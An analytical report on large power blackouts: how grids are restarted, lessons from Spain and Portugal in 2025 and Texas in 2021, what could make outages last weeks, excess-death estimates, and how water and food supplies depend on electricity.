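1. A blackstart unit starts on its own.
2. Operators choose a route through the dead network, isolate it and energise it. This cranking path carries power to another generator, the next-start unit, which uses it to start.
3. Operators connect customers in small blocks so that demand rises in step with generation. They now have an island, a patch of working grid with no link to any other.
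4. Other islands grow elsewhere. When two islands match in voltage and frequency and their cycles are in step, operators can join them. They also connect islands to any neighbouring grid that still has power.

Energising a long, empty line raises the voltage, the same problem that brought down the Spanish grid in 2025. Connecting customers lowers the frequency, and connecting too much demand at once can shut the generator off, so operators have to start again. A neighbourhood that has been dark for hours also draws more power than usual at first, because its refrigerators and heaters all switch on together.

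Restoration starts slowly and then speeds up because each generator that comes online lets operators reconnect more demand at a time. Suppose, for illustration, that the demand they reconnect in one step never exceeds 5 percent of the generating capacity of an island, a section of the grid running on its own. Portugal's 159-megawatt hydroelectric plant at Castelo de Bode could then pick up about 8 megawatts at a time. The country lost 5,900 megawatts of demand in the 2025 blackout, and reconnecting all of it at that rate would take more than 700 steps. A 990-megawatt gas plant could pick up about 50 megawatts at a time.

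Within an island, one generator usually has to hold the frequency constant as demand changes, while the others share the load. Not every plant is used to controlling frequency this way. One Texas transmission company told FERC that nobody had a verified list of plants that could take over this role if a contracted blackstart unit were unavailable. In October 2023, Texas regulators began requiring plant owners to report whether their plants could do it.

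### Eighteen hours in Spain and Portugal

The Iberian blackout is the best recent large-scale test of these methods. The grid collapsed at 12:33 p.m., and ten minutes later Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish grid, re-energised its first substation with power from France. It had energised the last by 4 a.m. the next day, and by 7 a.m. it was meeting 99.95 percent of demand (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

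According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), Spain first restored power through its links to France and Morocco and added black starts later, while Portugal began with black starts at two power stations. REN (2025), the Portuguese operator, used the 990-megawatt gas plant at Tapada do Outeiro to restore power to parts of Greater Porto. According to the Polish engineering association SEP, Portugal established its two power islands at 4:11 and 5:26 p.m. and reconnected its first line to Spain at 6:36 p.m.

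*Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025) traces where the power for Spain's restart came from. Spain's four working nuclear reactors shut down safely, with emergency generators running their cooling, and could not help with the restart. Gas plants raised their output from about 5 gigawatts before the blackout to about 12. France sent up to 2 gigawatts and Morocco 0.9, which together equal about 11 percent of the demand Spain had lost. Operators were meeting 51 percent of Spanish demand by about 11 p.m., ten and a half hours after the blackout, and restored the rest over the next eight hours.

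Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) reports that Spain had eight separate electrical islands by 3:30 p.m., but that some early black starts failed and some lines disconnected repeatedly. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* adds that several distribution companies and large customers had trouble communicating. The expert panel on the blackout recommended improvements in black-start capability, testing and communication. Nearly everyone still had power within 19 hours, so restoration plans can evidently absorb some failures.

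Spain had two advantages that another region might lack. Its equipment was undamaged, and France still had power.

### What can stall a restart

Several systems needed to restart a grid run on stored energy. Substation batteries power the relays and operate the breakers when the main supply is dead, but they usually last hours rather than days. After that, crews have to bring generators or operate the breakers by hand. Telephone networks also have limited backup power, and operators who cannot reach power stations or neighbouring control rooms cannot safely reconnect the sections of the grid that have been restarted separately.

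Fuel may be the most serious difficulty. A joint study by US regulators, quoted in EUCI's *Coordination of Texas electric and natural gas sectors*, found that in most cases companies cannot produce, process or transport natural gas without electricity. Yet most blackstart units in Texas burn gas. The state's grid operator ran simulations to check that it had enough of these units, but assumed they would keep receiving gas throughout the blackout.

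Backup fuel reduces the risk. Some Texas sites keep enough oil for 72 to 96 hours at full output, according to FERC. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) found less backup fuel elsewhere. Only three of the 11 reliability coordinators surveyed had rules on how much backup fuel a unit must have, and those rules required enough for 12 to 16 hours. The Iberian operators needed 15 and a half hours just to re-energise their transmission networks. A blackstart unit does not have to run until every customer has power again, but gas or oil deliveries must resume before its backup fuel runs out.

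Cold weather makes restoration harder. During a storm in December 2022, more than 150 blackstart units in the eastern United States, with about 19,000 megawatts of capacity, had outages. A blackout would add to the danger, because power stations use electricity to keep their pipes and instruments from freezing. NERC found that restoration plans had no clear criteria for how long a unit could stand idle in freezing weather before it needed extra protection.

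Both studies recommend that electricity and gas companies plan a restart together and decide in advance which gas facilities must get power early. This is cheap compared with building new plants, and it would help whether a storm or a hacker caused the blackout.

### Texas in February 2021

Texas came close to needing a black start in these conditions. As temperatures fell on the night of 14 February 2021, power stations began to freeze or run short of gas. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, lost 15,000 megawatts of generation in five hours, according to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021). Coleman's *2021 Cold Weather* records that the grid's frequency dropped to 59.3 hertz, against a target of 60.

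ERCOT's operators responded by cutting off power to customers. They ordered the first 1,000 megawatts of cuts at 1:20 a.m., had reached 10,000 by 4:30 a.m., and needed 20,000 by that evening. FERC judged this the correct decision. If the operators had waited, the low frequency could have made more generators disconnect, and the whole grid might have failed.

NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* reports that more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. Operators cut power for 70.5 hours, by as much as 28 percent of the state's peak demand. Operators normally spread a shortage by switching areas off in turn. But utilities also had to spare critical customers and keep another 25 percent in reserve for automatic disconnection if the frequency fell again. That left too little to rotate, so some people had no power for days while others kept theirs.

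The cuts also worsened the shortage. Most of the gas facilities investigators surveyed were not on the lists of critical customers, so utilities cut power to some of them, and gas production fell further. But 60 percent of the generating units that had fuel problems developed them before the first cut, so the cuts were only part of the problem. Texas regulators have since mapped critical gas and electricity sites.

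If the grid had collapsed, restarting it would have been very hard. All 28 of ERCOT's blackstart units used gas as their main fuel, according to Gas Processing News' *Texas (U.S.) grid over relies on natural gas to restore power* (2023). The news article *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas* says that 82 percent of them had an outage or ran at reduced output at some point in the storm, and that a total blackout could have lasted weeks. The 82 percent covers several days and the units did not all fail at once, so some would have recovered in time to help. But ERCOT could import at most 1,220 megawatts from its neighbours, less than 2 percent of its record winter demand. Relative to its size, Spain received several times as much help from its neighbours.

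Nobody can say with confidence how long Texas would have taken to restore power. But this is the most convincing way in the record for a large area to lose power for weeks, and it involves no destroyed transformers.

Texas also shows that a blackout can do severe economic damage without affecting 100 million people. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, cited by NERC, estimated that the outages cost the state's economy $80 billion to $130 billion. Even if all 4.5 million people had been without power for the full four days, or 432 million person-hours, the loss would be at least $185 per person-hour, compared with about $5 in 2003. Refineries and chemical plants lost half their February production, and some of the damage probably came from the cold itself. Even so, GovAI's estimate that $100 billion of damage requires a week-long blackout for around 100 million people looks too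 high for a region in severe weather.

### What sets the length of an outage

Long blackouts are rare. Johansmeyer cites a count of 34 major blackouts worldwide between 1965 and 2015 that lasted more than 100 hours, or about two every three years. Natural disasters caused most of them.

How long it takes to restore power depends largely on what people have to repair. In June 2024, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Albania, Montenegro and parts of Croatia lost power for only three hours, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on Balkans blackout in summer 2024* (2025).

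| Outage | What had to be put right | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Western Balkans, June 2024 | Grid had disconnected | Three hours |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Hackers had opened breakers | One to six hours |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Grid had disconnected | Up to about 18 hours |
| North America, August 2003 | Grid had disconnected | About 29 hours in New York City, longer in some places |
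| Texas, February 2021 | Power stations and gas wells had frozen | Nearly three days of cuts, up to four days for some people |
| Louisiana, Hurricane Ida, 2021 | Wind had wrecked lines and poles | More than a week for nearly half of the million households affected |
| Turkey, earthquake of February 2023 | Earthquake had damaged equipment | Up to two months in some areas |

Knake writes in *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid* that restoring power after the 2003 blackout took four days, but it probably took that long only in the slowest places, not for all 50 million people affected.

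Storms produce longer outages because crews have to rebuild the network pole by pole, and the last customers are often the hardest to reach. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, parts of Puerto Rico waited many months for power. The island could not draw power from a neighbour, and crews and materials from the mainland had to come by sea or air, whereas unaffected states could send people and trucks to Louisiana by road.

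Large transformers are harder to replace than poles. Replacing one can take months to years, because manufacturers build most of them to order and one can weigh hundreds of tonnes, which makes it hard to move. Utilities keep some spares, and US companies can share them through the Spare Transformer Equipment Program. These spares can cover a handful of losses, but probably not dozens at once in one region, especially if the transformers are of different designs.

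Losing transformers does not necessarily leave a whole region without power, however. Operators can often route power around a missing transformer, and if they cannot supply everyone, they can rotate outages. A large area might have restricted power for months, and a smaller area might have none. That would be very damaging, but operators could supply hospitals and water pumps first. The whole region would stay without power only if attackers destroyed so much that no useful grid was left to restart.

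### What a cyberattack could add

A cyberattack can make restoration harder than it was in Spain in at least three ways. Hackers can wipe the computers that operators use to see and control the grid, return during the recovery, and try to damage equipment.

Erased or disabled computers make it harder to restore power, but the smaller Polish plant recovered from backups in 2025, and the Ukrainian utilities switched to manual operation in 2015.

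American utilities might find it harder to switch to manual operation. Knake reports that most experts think the complexity of the US grid would make this difficult, and that some newer systems may not allow it at all. He suggests requiring utilities to keep manual controls and practise with them every year. Michael Assante, a former security chief at NERC, has argued for backup tools that are analogue or are not connected to any computer network.

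A rough calculation shows how much the loss of remote control might delay restoration. The United States has about 55,000 substations. If they are spread in proportion to population, a region with 93 million people, as in the Lloyd's scenario, would have about 15,000. If 1,000 crews each visited three a day, they would need five days to reach them all. Crews would start with the most important sites, so many customers would have power sooner. On these assumptions, manual work would extend a one-day restoration to several days, not several months.

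Attackers who return during the recovery could lengthen it. A few wrong commands might collapse an island with only one or two generators. Operators could disconnect the control systems and work by telephone, which would be slower but would leave the intruders little to attack. Staff would also have to decide whether to trust the readings on their screens. Unlike Ohio's operators in 2003, they would know that something was wrong with their computers and have reason to check the readings with someone on site.

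AI could help both attackers and defenders work faster. An attacker's AI agents might regain access faster than a human team could, while defenders' tools could search thousands of machines for planted software. Defenders have the advantage of being able to disconnect systems, but malicious software already inside an isolated system could still act without outside instructions.

Physical damage to equipment affects restoration time most, because operators can't fix a burnt-out transformer by switching to manual control or restoring clean backups. A long blackout over a wide area would require such damage at many sites. No hacker is publicly known to have damaged transmission equipment, though the attackers near Kyiv in 2016 apparently tried. Johansmeyer doubts that an outage caused by hackers would last as long as a week. Knake also expects power to return to most areas within days, but thinks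 some could be without it for up to several weeks.

### Ukraine's grid under bombardment

Ukraine provides the best evidence of how a grid holds up under repeated attack. Johansmeyer reports that the strikes of November 2022 left 4.5 million people without power, about 20 times as many as the 2015 cyberattack. The German think tank SWP found that conventional bombing had shut down 40 percent of the country's grid.

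Ukrainian engineers repaired what they could, rerouted power, and rationed the remaining supply with scheduled cuts. Foreign governments and companies sent replacement equipment. Russia kept attacking in later winters, including that of 2025–26, causing long daily cuts and, in some places, days without any power. Even so, Ukraine did not have a nationwide blackout lasting weeks.

Russia's attacks on Ukraine's grid are strong evidence against the idea that destroying part of a grid quickly leads to a complete and lasting blackout. Russia used missiles and drones, which wreck equipment much more reliably than hacking does, and it hit repaired sites again. To cause such a blackout, hackers would have to do more damage than Russia has, probably in less time.

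The comparison with Ukraine has limits. Ukraine's air defences stopped some of the missiles, its repair crews became very experienced, and neighbouring countries could supply some power. A country hit without warning would have less practice and perhaps fewer spare parts. Russia also spread its attacks over months and years, which gave engineers time to adapt. A simultaneous attack on hundreds of sites would not give them that time, but no one has managed such an operation.

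### When an outage would last weeks

A cascade followed by a competent restart takes hours or days, so something else has to go wrong for an outage to last weeks over a wide area. The record suggests four conditions that could do it:

- Attackers damage more large equipment than the region can replace or work around.
- The fuel supply fails with the grid, and blackstart units run out before anyone can restore it.
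- Neighbouring grids are also dead, or have too few connections to help.
- Crews cannot work or keep having to repeat their repairs, because of war, severe weather or continuing intrusions.

One of these alone may not be enough. Ukraine has had the first and fourth at once for years and has kept a reduced grid running with help from its neighbours. Texas in 2021 came close to having the second and third together, which is why a collapse there might have lasted so long.

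Hackers can directly cause the first condition only by succeeding at many sites at what they failed to do at one in 2016. They cannot cause a deep freeze, but they could choose to attack during one. How much help neighbours can send depends partly on geography. If a blackout hit only one part of the Eastern Interconnection, the rest could still send power, but Texas and Puerto Rico would get much less help in a blackout of their own.

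A cyberattack on its own is therefore much more likely to cause an outage of days than of weeks. If the outage did last weeks, most people would probably get at least some power back in the first several days, while pockets of the region waited much longer. Nearby areas with power could then send generators, fuel and crews.

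## How many people blackouts have killed

Even a blackout that ends within a day kills people, and most of those deaths are missing from official counts. Link 5 of the claim is that water, food and medical care fail faster than relief arrives. The death tolls of past blackouts are the most direct evidence of how much harm such failures have done.

### Two ways of counting

Officials usually count deaths one at a time, relying on a doctor or medical examiner to judge whether the disaster caused each death and record it on the death certificate. This works for someone killed by a generator's fumes, but it tends to miss someone with heart disease who died after climbing 12 flights of stairs, because people with heart disease also die on ordinary days.

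Researchers get around this by estimating excess deaths. They use deaths in the same place and season in earlier years to predict how many people would have died without the disaster, then subtract that prediction from the number who did die. The estimate includes deaths that nobody connected with the blackout, though it can't show which ones they were.

Excess-death estimates can also miss small death tolls. BuzzFeed News (2021) tried its method on Hurricane Harvey, which killed just over 100 people in Texas in 2017, and found no clear excess. In a state that large, 100 extra deaths fall within the ordinary variation from week to week.

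The two methods give very different estimates for the same event. The table shows 95 percent intervals, roughly the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Blackout | Official or confirmed count | Excess deaths | Interval | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | 6 | About 90 | Not given for the total | 14–15 August |
| Puerto Rico, 2017, from death records | 64 at first | 2,975 | 2,658 to 3,290 | September to February |
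| Puerto Rico, 2017, from a household survey | 64 at first | 4,645 | 793 to 8,498 | 20 September to 31 December |
| Texas, 2021 | 246 | 702 | 426 to 978 | One week |
| Spain, 2025 | 7 | 167 | 28 to 300 | Three days |
| Spain, 2025 | 7 | 72 | −202 to 319 | Seven days |

### New York, 2003

New York City lost power at about 4:10 p.m. on 14 August 2003 and had full power again by the following evening, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. Fox News reported that city health officials at the time linked six deaths to the outage, mostly from carbon monoxide poisoning.

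Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights Out: Impact of the August 2003 Power Outage on Mortality in New York*, fitted a statistical model to deaths in the city from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season, day of the week and long-term trends. About 90 more people died during the blackout than the model predicted, a rise of 28 percent. Accidental deaths more than doubled, but they are normally rare, so they made up only 12 of the 90. Heart and circulatory disease accounted for 38, respiratory disease for three, and other illnesses for 37.

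The total is uncertain. The interval for the rise in non-accidental deaths is about 12 to 41 percent, or about 36 to 125 deaths.

Anderson and Bell found that the risk of dying stayed slightly raised for the rest of August after the blackout. If the blackout had only brought forward the deaths of very frail people who would have died within days, deaths should have dropped below normal soon afterwards.

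### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017. According to *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018), the average household had gone 84 days without electricity and 68 without water by the end of the year. The government's death count that December was 64.

Kishore and colleagues sent interviewers to 3,299 randomly chosen households and asked who had died. Of the 9,522 people in those households, 38 had died between the hurricane and the end of December. That is a rate of 14.3 deaths per 1,000 people per year, 62 percent above the official rate for the same months of 2016. Scaled up to the whole island, the difference between the two rates comes to 4,645 excess deaths.

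The interval around this figure is very wide because the survey found so few deaths, according to the researchers' FAQ, published by the Harvard FXB Center (2018). At the 2016 rate, about 23 or 24 of the people in the sample would have died anyway. The estimate therefore rests on roughly 15 extra deaths, each representing more than 300 across the island. Five fewer deaths in the sample would have cut the estimate by a third. The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, because nobody was left to answer. A rough correction for this raised the estimate to 5,740.

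The governor commissioned a separate study based on death records. George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico* used monthly deaths from July 2010 to August 2017 to predict how many people would have died without the hurricane. It estimated 2,975 excess deaths from September 2017 to February 2018, and the government adopted this as its official toll.

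Excess deaths from Hurricane Maria are hard to estimate because it is unclear how many people were still in Puerto Rico. About 8 percent of the population left between mid-September and mid-February, which should have lowered the number of deaths. In *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025) counted 18,510 death certificates for the months around and after the hurricane, 1,650 more than the 16,860 a year earlier. But if the population had been 8 percent smaller throughout, about 15,500 deaths would have been normal, and the excess would be about 3,000.

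This correction is too strong, because people left gradually and those who left were young, with a median age of 25 according to Kishore and colleagues. The George Washington model is more careful because it accounts for age and sex, but its narrow interval doesn't include the uncertainty in its migration estimate. Cowan and colleagues cite a review of the competing estimates that puts the toll between 3,000 and 3,500. About 3,000 is the best figure available, and it lies well within the survey's interval, so the two studies don't really conflict.

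The original count of 64 was so low partly because most doctors had no formal training in filling in death certificates, especially in a disaster. Some also told the George Washington researchers that they were reluctant to link a death to the hurricane because the judgement felt subjective and they worried about liability.

### Texas, 2021

Texas's final count for the February 2021 storm was 246 deaths. Exposure to extreme cold killed 161 people, according to the state's breakdown in Insurance Journal (2022), and 125 of those who died of hypothermia were aged 60 or over. Another 25 people died when an existing illness got worse, for example because they could not get dialysis or oxygen. Road accidents killed 22, carbon monoxide 19, fires 10, and falls and similar injuries nine. Experts told The Texas Tribune (2022) that it might never be possible to account for every death.

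BuzzFeed News modelled weekly deaths from 2015 to 2019, removed deaths from COVID-19, and estimated that 702 more people than expected died in the week ending 20 February. The low end of its range, 426, is 1.7 times the state's final figure. Deaths from cardiovascular disease rose sharply that week, as they had in New York.

KUT (2021) reported that neighbouring states went through the same storm without widespread power cuts and had no spike in deaths. This is good evidence that the cold alone did not kill most of the 702. The blackout alone would not have killed them either, since an unheated house is harmless in mild weather.

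### Spain and Portugal, 2025

The Iberian blackout is the clearest evidence of how deadly a large power cut is without a storm, because the weather was mild and the cause was electrical. Officials linked seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal to it, according to *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026).

Two teams looked for deaths that the confirmed count had missed. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) used Spain's daily mortality monitoring system to estimate 147 excess deaths over three days. Their interval ran from −35 to 330, so the true number could have been zero. They also compared the same weeks in five other years, and 28 April 2025 had the twelfth-highest three-day excess of the 162 days compared, so a rise of this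 size is not especially unusual.

Konstantinoudis and Riou estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over the three days and found no clear rise in Portugal. Over a full week, the Spanish estimate fell to 72, with zero well inside the uncertainty interval. They trained three models on daily deaths in 22 regions of the two countries, accounting for temperature, holidays and COVID-19, and used the one that best predicted weeks left out of the training data.

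The blackout may have brought forward the deaths of very frail people by a few days, or four ordinary days may have added enough random variation to hide a real effect. The data aren't enough to tell which. But a ten-hour blackout in good weather evidently killed few people compared with the roughly 55 million it affected.

### How people die

Heat and cold are the largest danger when a blackout coincides with extreme weather. In June 2012, storms cut power across parts of the eastern United States, and a heatwave followed. *Heat-Related Deaths After an Extreme Heat Event* (Fowler, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) described 32 heat deaths in four states over the next two weeks. Half of the dead were 65 or older, and most had overheated at home.

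People also die trying to stay warm or keep the lights on. Generators, barbecues and fuel-burning heaters give off carbon monoxide, which has no smell and can kill a household in its sleep. Candles and improvised stoves start fires. These two dangers caused four of the eight confirmed deaths in the blackout in Spain and Portugal, although the weather was not cold.

Many people now depend on medical machines at home. In New York City, 7.6 percent of households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, and in some neighbourhoods the share is nearly 17 percent. *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout*, by Prezant, Clair and colleagues, found that failures of breathing devices drove up emergency calls and hospital visits during that blackout. Oxygen cylinders and batteries can cover a short outage. Dialysis patients usually need treatment several times a week, and their clinics need power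 and a lot of clean water.

Hospitals have backup generators, but these can break down, flood or run out of fuel. When Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, one large Manhattan hospital lost its backup power and had to evacuate about 300 patients, some of whom could not breathe without help.

In a long outage, interrupted medical care probably kills more people than anything else. Relatives attributed about a third of the deaths that Kishore and colleagues recorded after the hurricane to delayed or prevented care. In 14 percent of households someone could not get medicine, and in 9 percent someone found a clinic or hospital closed. Cowan and colleagues found 367 more deaths from cardiovascular disease than a year earlier, 232 more from Alzheimer's disease, 200 more from diabetes and 157 more from sepsis, but only 62 more from accidents.

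Falls and traffic accidents add to the toll, because people walk down dark stairs and traffic signals fail. Lifts also stop between floors, and in the 2003 blackout New York firefighters carried out about 800 lift rescues. Pumps stopped in buildings of more than six floors, so residents had no water unless they carried it up, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*.

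Older people are most at risk in nearly every study, but the age group most affected varies. In New York, the rise in deaths was greatest among people aged 65 to 74. In Spain, García-García and colleagues found the clearest rise among those aged 65 to 84, while Konstantinoudis and Riou found it among women aged 85 and over. These differences may well be due to chance. Poverty matters too. In Puerto Rico's poorest municipalities, the risk of death was 45 percent higher and stayed high until the study ended in February.

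### Separating the blackout from the weather

*Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* (Skarha et al., 2021) compared Florida nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma with homes that did not. Residents of homes that lost power were about 25 percent more likely to die within seven days of landfall and about 10 percent more likely to die within 30 days.

A 2025 study of the Texas storm, *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents*, also found extra deaths among people who already had nurses looking after them. Of 1,174 nursing homes, 231 reported losing power or water. Their weekly death rate rose by about 0.13 percentage points relative to the others, or roughly one extra death a week for every 770 residents. Worse weather or poorer repair at those homes may explain some of the difference.

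Konstantinoudis and Riou cite an 11 percent rise in deaths after a typhoon blacked out parts of the Tokyo area in 2019. But Yamasaki and colleagues (2024), who studied the same event in *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, concluded that the outages themselves had little effect on mortality.

Nobody has managed to separate the deaths caused by Puerto Rico's blackout from those caused by Hurricane Maria's other damage. The storm also wrecked roads, homes, clinics and the water supply. Remote areas went much longer without power, so if longer outages caused more deaths, those areas should have had higher death rates. Kishore and colleagues found no clear link between remoteness and death rates, but they had only 38 deaths to analyze and could easily have missed one.

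### Deaths per person-day without power

To compare blackouts of different sizes, it helps to divide the deaths by person-days without power, which are person-hours divided by 24.

If all 8 million New Yorkers were without power for the full 29 hours, the 90 deaths occurred over 9.7 million person-days, a rate of about 9 per million person-days. Some neighbourhoods had power back by early morning, so the true rate was probably higher. If the average outage was 20 hours, the rate was about 13.

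Estimating a death rate for Puerto Rico takes more assumptions. Rhodium Group's *The World's Second Largest Blackout* (2018) estimated that customers there and in the US Virgin Islands had lost 3.4 billion customer-hours of power by the spring of 2018, and treated each customer as a household. Puerto Rico had about 3.33 million people in 1.14 million households, or 2.9 per household. Applying that average to all the customers gives about 410 million person-days without power, so 2,975 deaths is about 7 per million person-days.

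This probably understates the rate a little, because the customer-hours include the Virgin Islands and run several weeks past the end of the death count. As a check, the survey's average of 84 days without power for 3.33 million people comes to 280 million person-days. Its estimate of 4,645 deaths works out to about 17 per million person-days, with an interval from 3 to 30.

The next table applies each rate to the 700 million person-days in GovAI's scenario, a week-long blackout of 100 million people. The table includes Spain and Portugal, where 55 million people lost power for about ten hours and the estimates for the two countries add up to 173 excess deaths. It also includes Texas, where the rate is based on 4.5 million people without power for four days.

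| Source of the rate | Person-days without power | Excess deaths | Deaths per million person-days | Deaths among 100 million people in a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2003 | 9.7 million | 90 | 9 | About 6,500 |
| Puerto Rico, death records | 410 million | 2,975 | 7 | About 5,100 |
| Puerto Rico, survey | 280 million | 4,645 | 17 | About 11,600 |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 23 million | 173 | 8 | About 5,300 |
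| Texas, 2021 | 18 million | 702 | 39 | About 27,000 |

The Texas rate depends heavily on how many people are counted as exposed. *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand* says roughly 12 million people lost power over five days. If all 12 million had been without power for all 70.5 hours of cuts, the rate would fall to about 20, and the projected toll to 14,000.

At Puerto Rico's 2016 death rate, about 17,000 people in a population of 100 million would die in an ordinary week. The New York and Puerto Rico rates imply that a week-long blackout would raise that number by about a third.

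A one-day blackout in a rich city and a six-month one in hurricane-damaged Puerto Rico give nearly the same rate. This is more likely to be partly a coincidence than a sign that deaths rise roughly in proportion to time without power, because the Puerto Rican figure has large errors in both directions. Deaths from the hurricane raise it, while outside help and the departure of 8 percent of the population lower it.

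### Why a straight line could be badly wrong

The projections could be far too low. New York's blackout ended before most people had run out of supplies. In a week-long blackout, households would run out of medicine and oxygen, and hospitals would run out of generator fuel. Puerto Rico had these shortages, but utility crews and federal support arrived from outside. In a region of 100 million, people would be competing for the same generators, and very few could move somewhere with power, as many Puerto Ricans did.

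If the death rate rises as reserves run out, most of the deaths could come in the last days of the blackout. Suppose people died at New York's rate for three days and at ten times that rate for the next four. About 40,000 would die, more than 90 percent of them in those four days. The multiplier of ten is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how steeply the rate climbs in a modern city. The starting rate would also be higher in a severe cold spell.

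The projections could also be too high. Puerto Rico's rate includes people killed by wind, floods and blocked roads, which a cyberattack would not cause. Some deaths happen in the first hours, when lifts stop and traffic signals fail, and would not recur every day. Some of the region would also get power back early, with hospitals among the first.

A blackout that killed 40,000 people would be one of the worst disasters in American history, but that is one person in 2,500. Puerto Rico's toll over six months was about one in 1,100, and the average home there had neither power nor water for more than two months. For 90 percent of Americans to die within a year without power, as is often claimed, the death rate would have to average more than 250 times New York's. Failing medical care could not kill that many, because most people don't need a doctor in any given month. Nearly everyone would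 have to lose water or food and stay without it.

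## How water, food and fuel depend on electricity

Two research teams have tried to work out how soon people in a long blackout would run out of water and food. *Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2010), written for the German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment (TAB), considers a blackout of at least two weeks across several German states. *Sensitivity of Infrastructure Sectors to the Disruption of Commercial Electric Power* (Stamber, Aamir and colleagues, 2019), from Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, examines when each sector of the US economy would stop working.

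Both teams reasoned from shorter outages and from what they knew about how much fuel, water and stock companies keep. They had no long blackout of a rich region to check their conclusions against. When the German team expanded its study into a book, *What happens during a blackout*, it noted that recent power cuts in Europe and North America had lasted a week at most, and only locally. Petermann and colleagues wrote that hardly anyone had modelled what a long outage does to water supplies, and Stamber and colleagues could not establish how many American water plants had invested in backup power.

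### From the first minute to the first harvest

The table below lists the failures in order, assuming that power stays off everywhere and nobody brings in fuel or supplies. Most of the durations come from the two studies, but a few come from narrower sources. *After the blackout in Spain and Portugal, is Germany prepared* (Müller, 2025) describes what stopped working in those countries on the first day. Dairy Australia's *Preparing for power outages* is a guide for farmers, and the U.S. Army publishes advice for households. The last row comes from *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023), which models a worldwide loss of electricity rather than a regional blackout.

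| Time without power | What fails | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Electric trains, traffic lights, most petrol pumps and many card payments stop; mobile networks overload | Müller; Petermann and colleagues; Stamber and colleagues |
| A few hours | Many German waterworks run out of stored water and backup power | Petermann and colleagues |
| 12 hours or more | American water systems run out of stored drinking water | Stamber and colleagues |
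| 12 to 24 hours | Generators at American mobile phone masts need more fuel | Stamber and colleagues |
| 24 hours | Farm generators that ventilate and water livestock run out of fuel | Petermann and colleagues |
| 36 to 48 hours | Unmilked cows begin to stop producing milk; food in a full freezer begins to spoil | Dairy Australia; U.S. Army |
| Two days | Most food warehouses run out of backup power | Petermann and colleagues |
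| Two to three days | Typical American telephone exchanges use up the fuel they keep on site | Stamber and colleagues |
| A few days | Shop shelves are empty; many of the banks that stayed open close | Petermann and colleagues |
| One week | Medical care breaks down across the area | Petermann and colleagues |
| Weeks to months | Generators fail for lack of maintenance, workers move away, and the area cannot feed itself | Stamber and colleagues |
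| First harvest | With the loss worldwide, farmers harvest 15 to 37 percent less of the main crops | Moersdorf and colleagues |

The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal lasted up to about 18 hours, which is close to the time in the table's fourth row. A week-long blackout, like the one in GovAI's $100 billion scenario, would last longer than the times in ten of the 12 rows. Most of the reserves that protect people on the first day run out on the second or third. This is the best reason to think that the harm would grow faster than the length of the outage, as the previous section's projections allowed.

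Some places would do much better than others in the same row of the table. For example, one hospital might have a week of fuel and another a day. The table also describes a blackout in which no neighbourhood gets power back, which is unlikely over a wide area after the first several days.

### Water

Water companies need electricity to pump water from the ground or a river, treat it, and push it through the pipes. During a blackout, water already pumped up to a tower or hillside reservoir can still flow down to customers, so higher districts lose their supply first. Homes store almost no water, so the 44.5 million Americans with their own domestic supplies, mostly wells, would generally lose water as soon as their pumps stopped.

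During a blackout, sewage keeps flowing downhill to the treatment plant whether or not the plant is working, so raw sewage can end up in rivers. Where sewage has to be pumped uphill, the pumps often have no backup power, and it can back up and spill out of the pipes. People also can't flush toilets without water. Petermann and colleagues expected a growing danger of disease. They also worried about fire, because people would cook and light their homes with flames while firefighters had little water. In a dense city, a fire could spread through a whole district.

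Losing the water supply could in principle kill more people than any other failure, because nobody survives more than a few days without drinking. But people need only a few litres a day to stay alive, a small fraction of normal household use, and they can collect it from a truck, a well or a river and boil it. Germany keeps 5,200 emergency wells for this purpose, or one for roughly 16,000 people. To give each person three litres a day, a well would have to supply about half a litre per second around the clock. That is not much water, but the wells are not spread evenly, and old or sick people could not carry it home.

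Puerto Rico is the strongest evidence that people can survive without running water. After Hurricane Maria, the average home there had none for more than two months. Many people died, but far fewer than if they had been left with nothing to drink. Outside help was part of the reason more people didn't die.

### Food

In a blackout, people run out of food even when their region still has some, because nearly every step between the farm and the kitchen needs electricity. Most food processing stops immediately. Warehouses still hold very large supplies, but much of the food is frozen, and few warehouses can keep it cold for longer than two days. Petermann and colleagues considered shops the weakest link, because people would buy more than usual just as deliveries became unreliable.

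Shops also have trouble selling the food they have. Banks can still transfer money to one another using backup power, but card terminals and cash machines stop, so people can be unable to spend the money in their accounts. Few shops have generators that can power more than emergency exit lighting. After Hurricane Andrew in the early 1990s, the owners of some home improvement stores in Florida installed generators large enough to run the whole store.

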